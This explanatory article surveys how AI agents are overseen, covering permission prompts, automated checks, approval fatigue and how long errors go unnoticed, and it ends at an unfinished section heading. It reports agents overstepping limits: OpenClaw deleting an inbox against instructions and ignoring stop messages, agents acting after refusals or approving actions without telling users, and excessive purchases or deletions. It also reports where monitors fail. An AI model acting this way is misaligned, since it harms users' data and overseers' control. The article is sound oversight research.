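# Surface and background AI agents, single and multi-agent systems: what each needs by way of oversight

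## What are surface agents, background agents and multi-agent systems?

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal on someone's behalf, deciding what steps to take and carrying them out itself. Chatbots answer questions and leave any action to the user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

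A surface agent works directly with a user, usually at the user's request. A background agent starts in response to an event, a schedule or a queue of tasks, and runs with little or no human contact. In a single-agent system, one agent decides every step, whatever tools it uses. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether they cooperate or compete.

Both differences affect oversight, which means the ability to see what an agent does, intervene in time and hold someone answerable afterwards. A person who asks an assistant to book a table can read the reply and object to it. If several agents pass work among themselves overnight, nobody may read it until morning, and it may then be unclear which agent made any mistake.

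### Agents, actions and traces

Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions, the oldest from a 1995 textbook, and describes agents as systems capable of increasingly complex goal-directed action "with limited external control". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, sets conditions for inclusion instead of choosing a definition. Among other conditions, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction and have write access to a computer, so that it could make changes as well as talk.

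A tool is any outside software that the model can operate, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model only produces output, mostly text. When that text contains a request, for example to open a file, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. An action is one use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. For an agent that emails its user a summary of the day's appointments, the trace would contain the original instruction, the calendar query, the entries returned and the email sent.

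### Two divisions and four combinations

The terms "surface agent" and "background agent" come from Google Cloud's web page *What is an AI agent?*, updated in 2026, which classifies agents by how they interact and by how many there are. Surface agents are "interactive partners" that respond to a user's query by answering it or completing a transaction, for example in customer service or education. Background agents are triggered by events and work through queues or chains of routine tasks with limited or no human interaction. A single agent uses external tools to pursue a specific goal, while agents in a multi-agent system collaborate or compete.

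Whether a system is surface or background does not depend on whether it has one agent or several, so the two divisions together give four kinds of system, though the page does not combine them. Each kind has an example among products released or in use in 2026.

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal assistants that each have their own cloud computer and browser. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, each user got one primary dot at launch, with teams of dots planned for later. A user can ask the dot to book a restaurant through OpenTable, a use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In this case the dot is a single surface agent, because it alone handles one person's request within the conversation.

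*Several agents behind a surface.* Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that, for a larger job, the same dot can start a thread in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or in ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. The user keeps chatting with the dot while another agent does the job. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Here the dot is the orchestrator and the Codex thread is the subagent.

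*One background agent.* OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on engineers who use it to fix code while they are away from their desks. When a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another) reports an error, a single agent fixes the failing tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work can do something similar for office work, turning new Slack and Teams messages into updated documents without a fresh request each time.

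*Several agents in the background.* Meta's personal agent Muse, also launched in September 2026, keeps working after its user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine. Muse's actions reach the internet only if the Sentinel approves them, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed.

Some might dispute that Muse is a multi-agent system, since the Sentinel takes no part in selling the user's car or planning the trip. But the Sentinel decides whether Muse's actions take effect, which satisfies the definition. If Meta had used a fixed list of forbidden websites, Muse would be a single agent with an automated check, meaning a program, often another AI model, that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. It can be hard to tell a check from a second agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety,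 security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act, and whether that makes every dot a pair of agents depends on how much the check works out for itself.

### Cases that strain the definitions

In the earlier example of a chat window with subagents behind it, the user talks only to the dot. The Codex thread takes its instructions from the dot, so to the user it is a background agent, even though a conversation is open throughout. In December 2026 OpenAI added an activity view that lists what a dot has in progress and lets the user stop tasks, which suggests that the conversation doesn't show everything. Calling the whole product a surface agent describes only its front end and leaves out the Codex thread, which may perform most of the actions.

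Google Cloud's division between surface and background agents combines what started the work with whether a person is there while it goes on. These usually go together, but not when a developer asks a coding agent to edit files and then leaves for lunch. It is still a surface agent by its trigger, but has become a background agent by human contact. Whether it keeps working depends on its permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. An agent like this stops at its next prompt and waits. If the developer has switched the prompts off, the agent carries on, and any mistake stands until the developer comes back. Human contact is therefore the better test for oversight, and the trigger is mainly a clue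 to whether a person is there.

Direct contact with an agent does not guarantee control over it either. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting the messages in her inbox in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security recounts that she sent it messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. She was in direct exchange with the agent and noticed the problem at once, but she had no stop control within reach.

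Background agents often stop to ask the user something. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and dots send messages with questions or decisions. During that exchange the user is dealing with a surface agent, but has not seen its earlier work. Even a user who reads the request carefully has seen less of how a purchase was chosen when approving it from a notification than after following the search. Some products let agents act without asking at all. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool companies use to build their own agents, requires approval of actions by default, but Staufer and colleagues note that agents with automatic triggers can run there without it.

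The last hard case is how to count agents. Suppose a company runs the same model twice, once with instructions to write code and once with instructions to review it. If each run has its own instructions and working memory and chooses its own next step, there are two agents, although there is only one model. If a single run drafts the code and then rereads it, there is one agent, however many roles its prompt assigns. Software frameworks can make the count less clear. Google Cloud's guide for developers describes a way for one agent to call another as if it were a function or tool. The calling agent then uses the subagent much as it would use a calculator, but the subagent makes its own decisions between the call and the answer, and an overseer who sees only the caller's trace will miss them.

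This also casts doubt on Google Cloud's claim that a single agent "can only handle one foundation model" (a large general-purpose model such as Gemini or GPT). Dots are a counterexample, since Samir Ahmed, who leads work on them at OpenAI, told Engadget that the assistant chooses which models to use. OpenAI also refers to the "family of models" that power them, and Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) names two, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. Google Cloud's claim could mean one model per step, but that wouldn't distinguish single agents from groups, because each member of a group also uses one model per step. The number of models varies independently of the number of agents, so counting a system's decision-makers requires looking at how its builders divided the decisions.

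### Interaction mode and autonomy

Dots also show why "surface" and "background" describe a period of use better than a product. During assigned work, a dot can operate its own browser and computer. It can run scheduled checks, such as reviewing a calendar every morning and reporting what is coming up. It can also look for useful information without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot doing proactive research may look through the sources its user has allowed and keep notes for itself, but its tools for this give it no direct way to message anyone, alter anything in a connected app or operate a browser. Users can loosen or tighten other permissions through Custom Rules, but those rules cannot lift this restriction.

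So the same agent may send an email at noon, once its user has approved it, but may only take notes at midnight, because OpenAI gives each mode different permissions. A safety assessment of "the dot" would be incomplete unless it covered both the conversations and the night-time work.

Interaction mode is distinct from autonomy, which is how much the agent decides. The Index rates autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which is based on the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). A morning calendar report involves no human contact but very few decisions. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, starts work when a user makes a request, and the user may sit in front of it throughout. Staufer and colleagues still put it at L4 to L5, because the user cannot easily steer it after making the request until it finishes.

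The Index itself sorts its 30 agents by interface, as they stood at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed.

| Interface | Agents | Usual autonomy | The person's part during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools (ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code) | 12 | L1–L3 | Often replies turn by turn; confirms some sensitive steps |
| Browser (Comet, ChatGPT Atlas) | 5 | L4–L5 | Few chances to intervene; some products ask before logins or payments |
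| Enterprise workflow (Microsoft Copilot Studio) | 13 | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 once deployed | Sets triggers and limits beforehand; often absent afterwards |

Google Cloud's "surface agent" would cover most of the first two rows, which differ sharply in how much a user can do once the work has begun. Its "background agent" matches the deployed half of the third row. An incoming email or a database change triggers these agents, and the Index records that six of the 30 can operate this way with no human involvement during the task. The ranges are loose, and a single product can span several levels, as ChatGPT Agent does from L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues worry that users of a single chat box may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions on the web. The interface types don't cover the number of agents, but the Index records that six products, all enterprise platforms, support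 a common protocol for agents to communicate with one another.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a more abstract approach, grading agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is how much an agent can change, taking into account the kind of environment it acts in. Goal complexity rises from one simple aim, through goals the agent must break into many competing subgoals, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on the first three and 2 on generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, now an old model, scores 3 for autonomy and efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The Index numbers its levels differently, so its L2 corresponds to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 of autonomy.

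Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy using a matrix of its power to cause change and its environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the effects pass through people) or physical. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same grade, 3, as one with intermediate powers in a mediated setting. Yue's inbox is hard to place in any of these environments because the deletions were real, no human intermediary carried them out, and nothing physical moved. This gap matters because many background agents do this kind of work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the matrix may need further dimensions, such as speed and reversibility.

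None of the four dimensions measures whether a person is present or how many agents there are. Autonomy comes closest, but it can change while human contact stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that external control may come from another AI system, and on that reading the Sentinel makes Muse less autonomous without adding any human contact. Their framework does support the point about periods of use. They argue that the same underlying model can have a very different profile when given new tools or a new setting, and that each deployment should be regularly reassessed.

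### Oversight before, during and after an action

A person is in the loop if an agent cannot proceed without their approval, and on the loop if they watch it work and may step in. These positions roughly match the approver and observer roles on the Index's scale. The same user can be in both within an hour. Muse needs approval for emails and purchases, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that it completes "low-risk" tasks without it. For those tasks the user is at most on the loop, and only while watching. A user who only reads the record afterwards is neither in nor on the loop.

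Oversight before an action means deciding what the agent will be able to do. Muse's users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. OpenAI's workspace agents have similar settings. Teams share these agents, and OpenAI runs them in the cloud so that they keep working when their users are not. According to OpenAI, the customer decides which tools and data an agent can use, what actions it can take and when it needs approval. Such limits hold whether or not anyone is watching, but somebody has to foresee a harm to set a limit against it.

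Oversight during an action includes permission prompts, automated checks, live viewing and ways to stop the agent. Five of the 30 agents in the Index offer live viewing of critical steps, and 20 document some way to pause or stop. Four agents that execute tasks autonomously have no documented stop option, and on some enterprise platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so undocumented stop options may exist, though they would be of little help to a customer who had to find one quickly.

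After an agent has acted, people can review its trace, but how useful that is depends on how detailed the trace is and how soon somebody reads it. Meta promises Muse's users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. Of the agents in the Index, ten provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning and six show only summarized reasoning. Even a full list of actions can omit what led to them. A dot builds up its own memory from the apps it connects to, and Search Engine Journal found at launch that users could not view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not remove what the dot had already saved. Users could remove a memory by resetting the dot, but that also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks, so a user who suspects that one bad memory caused an error has to delete much of the evidence to remove it.

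## How well do people supervise an agent they are watching?

A person watching an agent can approve its actions one at a time, interrupt it, or check its plans and results. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. People are poor at noticing a dangerous command among routine ones. They object to whole plans far more often than to individual commands, although nobody has measured how many bad plans they miss.

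### How a permission prompt works

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. When the model requests an action, such as deleting a folder, the program around it first checks the request against a set of rules described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The program allows requests to read or search files, because these change nothing, and any kind of request the user has allowed in advance. For anything else, it pauses the agent and shows the request to the user, who can approve it, approve it and ask not to see similar requests again, or refuse it. If the user refuses, the model has to try something else.

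A refusal stops one action but leaves the agent's goal in place. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. Users may also see no prompt for an action that needed approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares five commercial agents, reports that under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, an AI model sometimes approved actions without telling the user, in one case the creation of an email draft.

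A person judging an approval prompt has to know what the command will do, whether the task calls for it, and whether it can be undone. Often the prompt shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks ordinary but runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. A user would have to open the file to know what they were approving. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had let actions through automatically.

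Even a command that the user fully understands may be wrong for the task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command was valid and did what it appeared to do, so a user reviewing it would have had to compare it with what they meant and remember that other people might be using those branches.

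### An experiment with planted commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how carefully people read permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered.

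Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that uses a separate AI model, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They refused only six that it let through, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. Testers who met the planted command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

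The experiment's main weakness is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who thinks a machine is disposable may reasonably approve a command that would alarm them on their own laptop. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. So 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often developers would protect their own projects.

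Low stakes do not explain the decline over a session as easily, since testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between groups of people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers. In its account, Anthropic does not say how the timing of each command was chosen.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. It didn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, auto mode stopped only 0.4% of the harmless ones, which suggests that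 it is far from blocking everything. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, though the tester experiment suggests that few people do.

Some evidence comes from people's own projects, where they had real work at stake, which answers part of the objection. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and another AI model graded the harm.

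People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

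Yan's prompts, of which there were only 18, described each action in everyday language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the requests were excessive, so participants also had more reason to keep checking than a tester waiting for one bad command among dozens. But the 59.6% doesn't measure attention alone. Of 34 participants asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight, 30 agreed, quite possibly because they welcomed the help.

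Yan also tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts, and neither made people stricter. For one group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions without asking and referred the other ten actions to the participants. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, even though seven of the ten actions they reviewed were excessive. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Yan recruited some of this second group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

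### Single commands and whole plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The planted commands are better evidence. Late in a session, testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, barely more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse.

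Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of prompt. Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. About 43% of users active on the command line had written a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Practitioners who don't take these shortcuts may not supervise much better. One told Salerno and colleagues that reading and answering each request was exhausting, and another said there were too many to go through.

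Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. Claude Code can present a plan and ask the user to approve it before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Users are well placed to judge a plan because they know what they wanted and can read in ordinary language what they will get. A plan also comes once, at the start, while permission prompts interrupt work already under way.

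But the two percentages measure different things. Refusing a plan has little downside, and the option to refuse is labelled "No, keep planning", according to the blog post *Claude Code Planning Mode Posture Is Off Balance*. Many of the rejections may be requests for improvement. Nobody planted dangerous plans among the ordinary ones, so the share of bad plans that people approve is unknown. A sound plan can also lead to a harmful command. For example, an agent following the plan "Remove outdated branches" could delete a colleague's work.

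The contrast suggests asking people to approve plans and the few actions that cannot be undone, with the effects spelled out, and leaving routine commands to automated checks and limits set in advance. People can say how far an agent may go, and they are likely to notice when it has misunderstood the task, but they are much worse at spotting the one command that matters in a long run of them.

Developers' accounts of their own interventions fit this picture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had intervened because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may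 be rarer, so the difference doesn't measure users' skill at catching them.

### What changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through other companies' software. New users grant full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the share exceeds 40%, a level they reach after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops, and half of all turns last less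 than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used earlier, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. On this view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but it doesn't require approving every action. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

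These numbers have other possible explanations. Users who approve every action automatically get no prompts to refuse, so they may interrupt instead. Users who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have been more confident from the start than those who gave up. Most importantly, the study counts how often users intervened but cannot count the harmful actions they missed. Interrupting works well when an agent drifts off course over ten minutes, but it is little use against a deletion that takes a second, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw was emptying her inbox.

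The agent can also stop to ask a question, which Anthropic calls an important kind of oversight. According to the study's summary, Claude Code's questions outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one when the work is at its most complex, while the main text reports that the agent asks over twice as many questions on such work as on the simplest tasks. Both may be true, but only the first compares the agent with its user. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' coding sessions, found the agent asking much less often. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users mostly waited for the agent to finish before correcting it, and they sent corrections after roughly 46% of prompts.

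An agent's questions help only when it recognizes its own uncertainty. If it takes "clean up old branches" to mean the shared branches and sees no ambiguity, it has no reason to ask. Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic about people who supervise agents for a long time. They argue that using agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so its user starts approving them on a general impression. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and knows less about its current state, and so is less prepared when something unusual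 happens.

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, about people who operate automated industrial systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, operators' skills and awareness decline as the system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Wu and colleagues add, also from Bainbridge, that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer run, and that they get less practice at catching failures as failures become rarer. If this holds for coding agents, people could become worse at supervising an agent as it becomes more reliable.

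Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and they may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less watchful. Mitchell and colleagues present no case of this happening.

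Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan that is already running. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people will fail to learn it. They also argue that better logs and explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because these help only users who still have the attention to study them, and can create unwarranted trust.

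Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree that people stop examining each action, but disagree about whether the oversight that replaces this is any good. The tester experiment supports the claim that attention fades over a session, but a decline over 50 prompts doesn't show that people lose a skill over months or years. Settling the disagreement would require testing whether long-term users get better or worse at spotting harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose a remedy that would do this, in which an employer plants known errors in an agent's work and records whether its overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice doing the work without AI.

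### How developers say they supervise

Interviews and surveys show where people direct their attention, but they cannot measure how many errors people miss. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the large technology company where the researchers worked. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Some found that stopping an agent that had gone wrong and starting again was more effective than correcting it partway through.

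Reviewing the agent's code took a lot of effort because the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. To cope, some took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some accepted code because it passed its tests, even when the agent had written the tests. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know, where an agent is especially useful but its user is least able to check it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

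Wu and colleagues asked whether developers who are careful with code are also careful with permission prompts. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code, so careful code review will not make up for a careless approval. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of their agents' actions.

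Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among them, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such a problem. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey's results also count against the more hopeful reading of Anthropic's usage data. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more requests without close review and were no more likely to have other safeguards in place. On the other hand, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which is the behavior Anthropic describes. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible.

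Developers say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. If these accounts are accurate, developers should catch more dangerous commands in their own projects than Anthropic's testers did. But they may overestimate how careful they are, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

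Supervision is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it hardest to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to report doing this.

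Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve prompts for four kinds of sensitive action without close attention, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that permission prompts likewise preview which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change. They leave it to future experiments to test whether such previews would lead to better decisions or only to more confident ones.

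## What changes when an agent works in the background?

A diff or a permission prompt helps only if someone is there to read it. A background agent's mistakes last longer than a watched agent's, even if it makes no more of them, because hours or weeks can pass before anyone looks. People who don't have to watch an agent can also start many at once, which leaves less attention for each.

### What is lost and gained when nobody is there

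When an agent works in the background, the most obvious loss is the chance to correct it early. If a developer notices after two minutes that the agent has misunderstood the task, only two minutes are lost. If nobody notices until morning, the agent may have spent the night writing code based on that misunderstanding, and the developer has to work out which parts are worth keeping.

The agent also has nobody to ask. Suppose it reaches the instruction to "clean up old branches" at one in the morning and recognizes that the phrase is ambiguous. A user at the keyboard would have clarified it in a few seconds. Without one, the agent can wait, which is safe but may waste the night, or it can guess, in which case later work may depend on the guess. It could also leave the branches alone and continue with other work if the rest of the task doesn't depend on them.

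People who are watching an agent can object to actions they never thought to forbid. Someone who asks for figures on health spending is unlikely to write a rule against running commands on a government server, but would probably be alarmed to see the agent do it.

Consent becomes vaguer too. A user who approves an email has seen the recipient and the text, but one who schedules an agent to handle routine invoices every night has agreed to a kind of work. Months later, the agent may pay an invoice that the user would never have called routine, and it is hard to say whether the user consented to that payment.

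In return, the user can review the finished work without being interrupted every few minutes, which spares them some of the approval fatigue that prompts cause. They can run the program, compare the result with what they wanted and see what an early step led to, which they could not have seen when a prompt asked them to approve it. This works well for a draft or a proposed code change, which they can throw away, but badly for a payment or a sent email. The user also has to check what the agent did as well as what it produced, and they can't do that by treating the agent's plan as a record of its work, as some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did.

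### How long a mistake lasts

The number of mistakes an agent makes can be estimated separately from how long they last. Suppose an agent takes two actions a minute, and each has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, regardless of earlier actions. In eight hours it takes 960 actions. The probability that none of them is harmful is 0.999^960, or about 0.38, so there is about a 62% chance of at least one harmful action. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.96.

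Suppose someone reviews the trace and corrects every harmful action. Reviewing every minute rather than once at the end leaves the 62% unchanged, because each review comes after the action and doesn't make the next one less risky. But it greatly shortens the detection delay, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone responsible learns of it. A harmful action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the eight hours, so a review at the end finds it after four hours on average. By then the agent has taken about 480 further actions, any of which may build on the error.

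The delay is somewhat longer for the first harmful action of the night, which tends to come before the midpoint. In runs with at least one harmful action, the first comes about 405 actions in on average and goes unseen for more than four and a half hours.

The error rate of 0.001 is an assumption, and the 62% depends heavily on it. At one harmful action in 10,000, the chance of any harm in a night drops to about 9%. The average delay before somebody sees a harmful action stays at four hours, because it depends on when they look, not on how good the agent is.

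Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that has deleted the wrong file may write a replacement from memory, then change other files to match it. Suppose one unnoticed error makes each later action ten times as likely to be harmful, until a reviewer fixes the problem. More frequent review then reduces the number of harmful actions as well as how long the harm lasts.

| Review | Average delay, independent errors | Further actions in that time | Harmful actions expected, independent errors | Harmful actions expected, one error raising the risk tenfold |
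|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 30 seconds | Fewer than 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | About 60 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Once, after 8 hours | 4 hours | About 480 | 0.96 | 4.0 |

Hourly review removes most of the extra harm in this example and takes far less effort than 480 separate checks, which nobody would do attentively. The table overstates how much a reviewer would catch, since people miss things, as Anthropic's testers did.

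Errors can also share a cause from the start. Suppose the agent misreads its task in one nightly run out of 20, after which 2% of its actions are harmful, and does no harm in the other 19 runs. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but now only 5% of nights include any harm, and a bad night includes about 19 harmful actions. Someone who checked after the first hour of a bad night would find two or three harmful actions on average and could prevent about 17 more. Misunderstandings may cause most of the harm, judging by the reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening. If so, an early check is much more useful than an equally careful one at the end.

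### Runs that last for days

An eight-hour run is no longer especially long. Most Claude Code turns are short, but Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That month, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the coding company Cursor described a group of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser.

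By July 2026 OpenAI was internally using a general-purpose model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI writes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the actions of such models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". At the rate in the example, an agent that ran for three days would take 8,640 actions and would almost certainly do something harmful. A single review at the end would find a harmful action an average of 36 hours after it happened.

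Some actions in a long run are also riskier than others. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them specifically to remember. A limit that the user set on Monday may therefore have less effect on Wednesday, when the user has been away longest. OpenAI also observed that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A person who returns on the third day and checks only the last few actions could miss this. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behavior that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

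This is the developer's account of its own unreleased model, and it gives no error rates. It is good evidence that such runs happen and that tests on shorter runs can miss problems, but it doesn't show how often typical long runs go wrong.

### The Medicare portal: 12 weeks

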